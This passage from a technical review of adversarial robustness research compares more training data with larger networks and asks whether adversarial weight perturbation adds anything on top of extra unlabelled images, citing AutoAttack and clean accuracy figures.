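Results on other kinds of robustness don't establish a general ranking of more data and larger models either. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested corruptions, masks and changes of style, without a norm limit. It reports that ten times as much data lowered the success rate of these attacks by about 3.2%, and a network ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. Against norm-bounded attacks, however, Bartoldson and colleagues improved on the previous record at equal compute with a smaller network and more data.

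AWP seems to overlap with extra data. In the leaderboard copy in *Initial Query*, adding AWP to a wide 28-layer network trained with unlabelled images raises AutoAttack accuracy from 59.53% to 60.04% and lowers clean accuracy from 89.69% to 88.25%. This half-point gain is much smaller than the 2 to 3 points AWP adds to 18-layer networks trained without extra data. The difference in network size could explain some of this, but we would also expect a smaller gain if AWP and extra data both keep the network from fitting a limited set of images too closely.

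The Moreau-envelope method, which also smooths training through a second set of weights, kept its 3.3-point advantage with TRADES when extra images were added. The largest runs still use weight averaging, alongside generated data, TRADES and softened labels. Bartoldson and colleagues do not list AWP among their settings, and they did not test whether it would still help a network trained on 300 million generated images.
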